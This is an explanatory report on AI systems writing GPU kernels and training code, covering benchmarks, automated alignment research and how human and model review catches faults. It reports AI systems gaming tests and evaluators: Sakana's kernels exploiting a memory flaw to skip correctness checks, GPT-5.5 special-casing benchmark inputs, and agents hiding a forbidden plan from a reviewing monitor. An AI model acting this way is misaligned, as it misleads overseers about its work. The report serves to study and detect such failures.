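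In the first KernelBench results, the strongest models of early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks. When models could revise their kernels using error messages and timing data, the highest share of tasks on which any model beat PyTorch rose from 12 to 43 percent on Level 1, from 36 to 72 percent on Level 2 and from 12 to 18 percent on Level 3.

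### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and improves them by evolution. The company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange et al., 2025), the original paper, also presented an archive of the kernels as a "verified" dataset.

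Outsiders soon ran the kernels. An X user called main_horse tested one with a claimed 150-fold speed-up and reported that it was three times slower (post cited in *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system had found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. In the statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, the company apologized, said it had made the evaluator more robust and promised a revised paper.

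Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common hack that fits Sakana's description. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct output in the GPU's memory. If the program then frees that memory, the new kernel may receive the same region for its own output. A kernel that does nothing, and is therefore extremely fast, leaves the old answer in place, and the evaluator accepts it.

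Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said that the real gain was closer to 10 to 100 percent, based on preliminary results, according to a Nikkei Asia report quoted in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A gain of 100 percent means twice as fast, which is far below the original claim. The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduced robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

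### CUDA Agent

Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained ByteDance's Seed1.6 language model to write GPU kernels, using PPO on 6,000 practice tasks. The resulting system, CUDA Agent, can write code, compile it, read the errors, measure the speed and try again, for up to 200 turns per task in the evaluation.

The reward has four values. A wrong kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets at least 1. That rises to 2 if the kernel is more than 5 percent faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats *torch.compile*, PyTorch's own optimizing compiler, by that margin. When the reward was the speed-up itself, the kernels beat torch.compile on 60.4 percent of tasks instead of 96.8 percent. Dai and colleagues explain that raw speed-ups favour easy tasks and are sensitive to outliers.

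According to the abstract, CUDA Agent was faster than torch.compile on 100, 100 and 92 percent of tasks at the three levels. The paper's results table gives slightly lower figures, which are consistent with the overall figure of 96.8 percent.

| Level | CUDA Agent, abstract | CUDA Agent, results table | Claude Opus 4.5 | CUDA Agent's average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 72% | 1.87 |
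| 2 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 2.80 |
| 3 | 92% | 90% | 50% | 1.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5 worked with the same tools and feedback, so the comparison suggests that the special training helped.

After the Sakana episode, Dai and colleagues took precautions against reward hacking. The agent could not change the test scripts or search the web, and the evaluator blocked kernels from calling PyTorch's ready-made functions. But the correctness check still used five random inputs, as in the original KernelBench.

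### NVIDIA's seven-day search

Attention is the most demanding target so far, because experts have spent months tuning its kernels for each new generation of chips. *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) describes a search at NVIDIA that competed with two of these kernels on the company's B200 chip, FlashAttention-4 and the one from NVIDIA's cuDNN library.

In evolutionary search, the variation operator is the step that produces a new version from earlier ones. AlphaEvolve's language model only writes the edit, but in AVO (agentic variation operators), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 handles the whole step. It decides which earlier versions to study, reads hardware manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, and tests and repairs its changes before submitting a version. The search keeps a version only if it passes the correctness check and is at least as fast as the best one so far.

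Over seven days, the agent tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions. The largest gain that Chen and colleagues analyse came from removing a check. An attention kernel processes a text in blocks and sometimes has to rescale its running total when a new block arrives. Version 19 checked whether rescaling was necessary, which made groups of threads wait for one another. Version 20 always rescaled, multiplying by 1 when nothing had changed. This made the kernel 8.1 percent faster on average when every word could attend to every other, and 1.6 percent faster when words could attend only to earlier ones.

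The final kernel was up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5 percent faster than cuDNN. When texts were short and attention was not restricted to earlier words, the differences were within measurement noise. Chen and colleagues later tested 80 combinations of text length, batch size and masking, most of which were not used in the search. The kernel was faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74 of them, with an average gain of 3 percent, and faster than cuDNN on 68, with an average gain of 10 percent.

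A 3 percent gain over code that experts had tuned for months is impressive, but agents don't reliably beat experts. In a shorter experiment of about 11 hours per task, AVO's kernel for one form of attention was faster than the reference on only 10.5 percent of workloads.

### A stronger baseline and hidden tests

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford reexamined KernelBench in July 2026. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and they scored the fastest correct one.

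Zhang and colleagues' most important change was to turn on TF32, a PyTorch setting, in KernelBench's baseline. TF32 lets PyTorch multiply matrices of single-precision numbers on *tensor cores*, circuits built for matrix multiplication in recent NVIDIA chips. It rounds the numbers more coarsely and can be up to eight times as fast. An engineer can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off, so a machine-written kernel could appear much faster just by using tensor cores.

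They also checked the kernels on inputs that the models had not seen. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, and the new tests also multiply them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0. If the input has exactly the dimensions used in the benchmark, the kernel returns it unchanged, which is correct as long as no number is negative. For any other dimensions, it runs a real ReLU kernel. It scored a 374-fold speed-up under the old tests and failed when the inputs were negative.

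Three tasks were flawed in a different way, because their correct output is always zero. One of them reduces every positive number to 0 and then raises every negative number to 0. For all three tasks, GPT-5.5 returned zeros without doing the computation, with speed-ups of 34 to 235 times. The outputs were correct but didn't measure its ability to write kernels, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks.

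With the stronger baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels took about 14 percent longer than PyTorch. The average is a geometric mean, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast average to 1. No model's average reached 1 on any level.

The baseline accounted for most of the drop on Level 2, where it lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on Level 1, which has many simple operations like ReLU. They lowered the average there from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

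The kernels can be useful even with an average speed-up below 1. GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 53 percent of tasks, and an engineer could keep the old code for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also measured peak memory, which earlier results had not included. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 percent used more memory than PyTorch. A kernel that needs too much memory can crash a large job even if it is fast. Some kernels used more memory without running faster. One by Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to avoid a step that NVIDIA's library already handles efficiently. It used 81 percent more memory and ran about four times slower.

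### What the lower scores leave open

These results don't refute those of CUDA Agent or AVO, because the seven models had to write each kernel in one turn, without seeing compiler errors or timing data. Such feedback makes a large difference. When Dai and colleagues trained a model to write kernels in a single turn, it beat torch.compile on 14.1 percent of tasks, compared with 96.8 percent for the full agent.

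The low scores also depend partly on the number format. In BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on Level 2 even with the hidden tests. Its kernels save time by combining operations and moving less data, which matters more when the multiplications are fast. NVIDIA's search also used BF16 and competed with expert kernels, so the problem with the TF32 setting doesn't apply to it.

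The main text of the CUDA Agent paper doesn't mention TF32, so some of the reported speed-up could come from a slow baseline. Zhang and colleagues expect that many published KernelBench results would change substantially under their tests, but they did not test CUDA Agent. They also warn that an agent with many turns could use its failures to learn how to pass the hidden tests without fixing the underlying error.

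A contest offers some outside evidence that agents can write competitive kernels. A University of Washington team entered kernels written entirely by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in a competition with 245 submissions at the MLSys 2026 conference. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team won one of the tracks for fully agent-written kernels and came second in a track for agent-assisted work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that its agents achieved an average speed-up of 38 percent on 235 problems in three weeks, but this is the company's own measurement.

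### How a kernel can pass its tests and still change training

Zhang and colleagues tested only inference, the use of a trained model. NVIDIA's attention kernel covers only the forward pass, which computes a network's output. Training also needs the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Training repeats both passes many thousands of times, and a small error in either can change what the model learns.

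Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel for the hinge loss that passed all the hidden tests but would be harmful in training. The hinge loss compares predictions p with labels t of 1 or −1 and averages max(0, 1 − p·t). In the benchmark's version, each column of a large table of predictions has its own label, but the kernel applies the labels to the rows.

Suppose the table has two rows, each with predictions 0.9 and 0.1, and the labels for the columns are 1 and −1. The correct losses are 0.1 and 1.1 in each row, for an average of 0.6. Training with the correct loss would raise the predictions in the first column and lower those in the second. The faulty kernel gives losses of 0.1 and 0.9 in the first row and 1.9 and 1.1 in the second, for an average of 1.0. Training with the faulty loss would raise all predictions in the first row and lower all those in the second, so the model would learn from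 the wrong labels.

The tests missed the error because they used random predictions. When predictions are unrelated to the labels, mixing up the labels barely changes an average over a billion entries, so the kernel stayed within the tolerance and scored a speed-up of 8.3. Zhang and colleagues found the error only by having two language models read the code of 453 fast kernels that had passed. Both models flagged six, and the team judged four of these to be hacks. One of the models also flagged eight kernels with incorrect algebra whose outputs happened to fall within the tolerance.

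Kernels can also fail on shapes that the benchmark doesn't use. GPT-5.5 wrote an attention kernel that adds up at most 128 terms, which is enough for the benchmark's network. At the network's default width of 512, it would skip three quarters of the terms without raising an error. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a legitimate optimization because fixed sizes make kernels faster. Reusing the kernel is safe only if the user knows about the limit.

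Rounding errors are harder to notice. Many networks contain layers that subtract the average from a group of values and divide by the square root of their variance. A quick way to compute the variance is to take the average of the squares and subtract the square of the average. For 0, 1 and 2, this correctly gives 0.67. The variance of 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 is also 0.67, but in single precision both terms round to 100,020,000, and the result is 0. The layer then divides only by the square root of a small safety constant, typically 0.00001, so the largest value comes out as 316 instead of 1.22.

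GPT-5.5 used this shortcut in a kernel that was accurate to within 0.0001 on the standard inputs but off by 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the formula, but that may not be the whole explanation, since tripling every value multiplies both terms by nine and leaves the relative error about the same. In any case, a layer's inputs shift as a network trains, so late in a run a kernel can receive values that no test covered.

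None of these studies documents a machine-written kernel that passed its tests and then damaged a real training run. The closest case is the training of CUDA Agent, where ordinary software caused the problem. In Dai and colleagues' first attempt, performance collapsed after 17 steps. They traced this to word fragments to which the model gave probabilities of around one in a billion. The separate programs for generating text and training the model could use different number formats, and so calculate slightly different probabilities.

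PPO divides one of these probabilities by the other. If one program gives a word fragment a probability of 0.000000001 and the other gives it 0.000000003, the difference is far below a tolerance of 0.001, so a test comparing the probabilities would accept it. But the ratio is 3 when it should be 1. PPO's clip doesn't limit a high ratio when an action has gone badly, so the fragment would affect the weights three times as strongly as it should. Dai and colleagues solved the problem by first training the model on examples of kernel writing, which made such fragments more likely, and by training the critic in advance. The later run stayed stable for all 150 steps.

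## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: models writing the code that trains their successors

Besides kernels, developers of large models need programs that prepare data, coordinate thousands of chips, restart crashed jobs and test the results. Language models now write most of the new code at Google and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which measure lines of code, tasks or hours of work. These are easier to count than decisions about how a model learns.

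### Lines of code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other programs generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. The company's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

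In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. About seven months later he was saying this was true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it was not. Google reports that AI writes 75 percent of its new code, but that figure includes code for products such as search, maps and phones.

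Anthropic's codebase also includes code that isn't for training. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors in the service Anthropic sells to other companies. In another of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to a single debugging setting in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Such debugging gets training running again but doesn't change what the models learn.

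Even for training code, the share of lines a model writes doesn't measure its share of the design decisions. If a researcher asks Claude to replace one loss with another, Claude might write 300 lines to compute, record and test the new loss, but the researcher chose it. Conversely, if the request leaves a constant open and nobody changes the value Claude fills in, Claude has made a design decision in one line. Short changes can matter a great deal, as the time-out code for the walking robot did.

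### A speed test on training code

Anthropic tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

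The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up is good evidence that the models got much better at this task. But Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the 52-fold figure as a real training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. For example, when AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel that Google's experts had already tuned, it saved 1 percent of Gemini's training time.

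### Tasks that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed the R&D Automation Index, which is based on tasks instead of lines of code. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find the problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

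By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

Even when Claude "leads" a task, a person has decided that the task is worth doing. The ratings are also uncertain because Anthropic's own models made them, using internal records such as Slack messages. Decisions that people reach in conversation may not appear in those records, which could make Claude's share look larger than it is.

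OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With an eight-hour day, that is about 25 hours of agent work, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

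OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This finding only weakly supports OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment can take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents made most of the decisions.

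Anthropic tested research decisions more directly, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's proposals were judged better 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 percent.

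In these cases, the researcher had chosen a poor next step. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that newer models are better at noticing a poor choice, but it gives little reason to think that they choose better than researchers overall.

### Agents that design the training

In a few experiments, agents have designed the training method itself. Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of this gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents'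 method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models: deception, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), answering harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak", following instructions hidden in data, power seeking, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each, a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

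The search is an outer loop like those in earlier sections, but the agents have more freedom in what they can change. Other agents first survey the published research. Each of the five agents then proposes a method, which can include a new loss, new training data or direct changes to the model's weights, and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate Claude model checks the code against the rules, which forbid using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator scores it. The five agents can read one another's results and code. A search lasts up to 48 hours.

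### How the fixes were scored

Each behaviour has three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before training and the optimum is 1. A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap.

The fitness is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of their product for n benchmarks. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third, its fitness is 0.34, while an ordinary average would be 0.62. If it makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its fitness is zero. This makes it harder to score well by fitting a single test. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

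The evaluator also disqualifies a method that clearly harms the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. A method that causes a small loss can still pass, because the rule applies only when the trained model's confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, an automated tool that converses with a model and tries to provoke it into misbehaving. The Petri results are the strongest evidence for these methods because nobody used those results to select them, whereas the benchmark scores helped decide which of the leading methods to test further.

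### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had published on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea.

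But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. There were also only about four human ideas for each behaviour, against roughly 150 scored methods from the agents, and the best of 150 noisy results tends to look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that agents with fast feedback can find better methods than experts can propose on a first attempt. It is not known whether the experts would still lose if they had the same feedback.

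In another experiment, 30 searches started from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose themselves. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on this kind of problem. But all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so they all had human ideas to draw on.

Unlike the searches for Lion or DiscoRL, this search mainly chose and combined existing training methods, as many people do when they improve a model. For power seeking, 95 percent of the proposals used preference training, usually DPO. For sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. When a language model filtered out proposals that weren't novel enough, benchmark scores were as good or better. In the Petri tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse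 on sycophancy.

### Training a stronger Claude model

Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This case is the closest to a model training its successor. The agent could write the training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent.

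That comparison favours the agent. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, but here the agent was optimizing the Petri score directly, and 65 percent was its best result. Anthropic's full training presumably also had to address problems outside the ten. The small number of examples is also less surprising because the early version had already been trained on some alignment-related data. The result shows that an agent can write useful training data for a model stronger than itself, but not that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

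### Cheating and the choice of problems

Because agents wrote the training code, Chen and colleagues looked for reward hacking in the outer loop. A Claude-based monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4 percent). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or hid a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed the code. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for its target behaviour, and none became a reported result.

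The true rate of cheating could be higher. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and judged suspected cheating, so if one copy failed to recognize a trick as cheating, the others might also miss it. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring.

People also chose problems that have a usable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such score and depends on judgements that are hard to check. Their main concern is that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could make systematic errors that people and other agents both miss, leaving a company confident in a model that is not safe. Chen and colleagues agree that their own results may not extend to such work, and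 they did not test whether the fixes last if the model later goes through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

This experiment's code and benchmarks are public, so outsiders can read and rerun them, which they cannot do with Claude's training code.

### How much faster models are improving

If models write most of the code and lead a quarter of the research, new models should arrive faster or improve more. The main disagreement is about how large this effect is, and estimates of it have risen quickly.

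In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the real figure was lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's poor record of judging how much AI speeds them up.

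In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. About a month later, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

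The most thorough estimate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the estimate applies to "well specified tasks", the kind that benchmarks measure.

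The table compares this estimate with Anthropic's other figures.

| What it measures | Increase | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program, compared with the starting code | about 52 times | April 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output, compared with working without AI | about 4 times | March 2026 |
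| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, as estimated by METR | about 2 times | October 2026 |

The figures have different baselines, but they shrink as the measure gets closer to the finished model. Amdahl's law, which also limited the effect of AlphaEvolve's kernel, is a likely reason. If writing code took half of a project's time and became eight times as fast, the whole project would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The other half would include waiting for experiments, deciding what to try and reviewing code. Anthropic says code review has already become a bottleneck.

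METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but not necessarily all of it. If models improve twice as fast and AI accounts for at least half of the additional speed, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with the one in the Opus 5.5 report.

Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers disagreed on some points. Public data make a weaker case for acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that, with only the released models, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump that did not lastingly change the rate of progress. That argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Including them also raises one estimate of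 the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could speed up further by default. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk showing other developers how to go faster.

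## What human review of machine-designed training can catch

As models write more of the code that trains other models, people spend more of their time checking it. A reviewer can read a change, test it on cases its author never saw, train a model with it and compare the results, study how that model behaves, or look for flaws in the evaluator that approved it. Each of these checks can miss honest mistakes, and a fault that a model deliberately concealed would be harder to catch with any of them.

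### Reading the change

Reading the code works well when a fault is visible in a few lines. For example, Eureka wrote an "angular velocity penalty" that shrinks as the robot hand spins the object faster.

It is much harder to predict from code how a rule will behave over a whole training run. A reader can follow every line of VAD-CFR and still not know whether its two opposing factors help. Other faults depend on something outside the code under review. The walking robot's restart code looked harmless, and a reviewer could have spotted the problem only by knowing that the critic had no clock. Disco103 has no lines to read, so Luo had to learn about its memory by altering it.

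Searches also produce far more code than anyone can read. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a single run can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly judged the programs by their scores and by pictures of the results.

### When reviewers fall behind

Some of the best evidence on how review changes when AI multiplies the amount of code comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the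 average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

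The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment doesn't show whether anyone read the code. AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer, which suggests that reviewers who did engage were not careless with them.

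The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The company may have lost little by reviewing less, either because AI reviewers caught the same faults or because many human reviews had never caught much. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which supports this reading.

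Alternatively, these measures may no longer show when quality declines. A high merge rate means little if approval has become easier, and developers reverse a bad change only when somebody notices the problem. The measures also leave out service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out other problems.

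Both readings fit this company's data, but the second deserves more weight for training code. Users soon complain about a bug in a payment page. A slightly wrong loss function still produces a finished model, and nobody knows to reverse the change because they never see the somewhat different model that the correct loss would have produced.

AI reviewers may not solve the shortage of human time either. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not find it easier to keep up. Some organizations have given up on human review. The same paper quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid humans from reviewing code.

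### Hidden tests and model judges

Two obvious ways to save human attention are to run tests that the code's author cannot see and to have a language model judge the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared both with human review. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, each in a folder with test cases and a testing script, both of which the agents could read and edit. They held back 30 percent of the test cases for each problem, up to a maximum of ten.

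The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all three models. A few submissions had the expected answers written into the code. More often, an agent wrote a *heuristic solution*, which passes many tests without solving the problem. One kind works out the answer for small inputs and returns a fixed value, such as 0, for large ones. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted heuristic solutions to 21 percent of the problems with sound tests.

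Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Ten of these were hacks or heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a rare case, so a reviewer who treated every failure as cheating would have misjudged them.

The hidden tests also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every test. The hidden cases were a random sample of the original tests, so they had the same gaps. Similarly, the faulty hinge-loss kernel passed its hidden tests because they all used random predictions. Hidden tests work best when they use different kinds of cases from the visible tests, not just different numbers.

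The final test data should be fully separate from the data used in the search. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports on 11 searches for better computer-systems code. One search used a 30 percent sample of the recorded workloads, and its final result was measured on the full set, which apparently included that sample. Testing on the full set gives some protection against overfitting, but less than testing only on new workloads would.

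In the EvilGenie study, the model judges received the problem and the finished code, but not the tests. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known hacks. GPT-4.1 made no errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that adding hidden tests helps little.

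That conclusion is probably too optimistic. People examined 27 problems, nearly all of which a judge or another automatic check had flagged, and only spot-checked the rest. The study would most likely have counted a hack as honest work if every automatic check missed it. It also used human judgement as the standard for everything else, so it can't show how often people are wrong.

Contest solutions are also shorter than training code. Gabor and colleagues note that a judge METR used on more complex tasks raised false alarms in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5 in their own study. They also cite research in which judges did substantially worse on changes to large codebases than on contest problems.

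### Retraining and comparing

A reviewer who can't predict what a change will do can train one model with it and another without it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this to study a flaw in a reward function.

In one study, models solved puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, says which go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple reward function checks whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. But the answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" passes this check without stating any rule.

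A stricter reward function also renames the trains and applies the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works because the cars keep their colours, but the list of names fails because there is no longer a train 0.

Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with the procedure for Olmo 3, an open language model, using a simple reward function for one and a strict version for the other. Partway through training, the model with the simple version began to pass by listing trains, and the gap between its scores under the two versions kept growing. The gap stayed near zero for the model with the strict version. Because only the reward function differed, this is good evidence that the simple version caused the shortcut, though the experiment covers only one kind of puzzle.

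Retraining revealed the fault because Helff and colleagues had already thought of the renaming test. The simple score alone would not have shown it. A short trial would not have shown it either, because the gap appeared only in the middle of training.

Chance is another obstacle. When Liu and colleagues trained five policies on the same reward for the kettle task, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.38. Suppose a reviewer compares an old and a new reward on a task this noisy, with five runs of each. The standard error of the difference is

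0.38 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.24

If a change lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, the reviewer could not distinguish the drop from this noise. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 115 runs of each version. Many researchers don't report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

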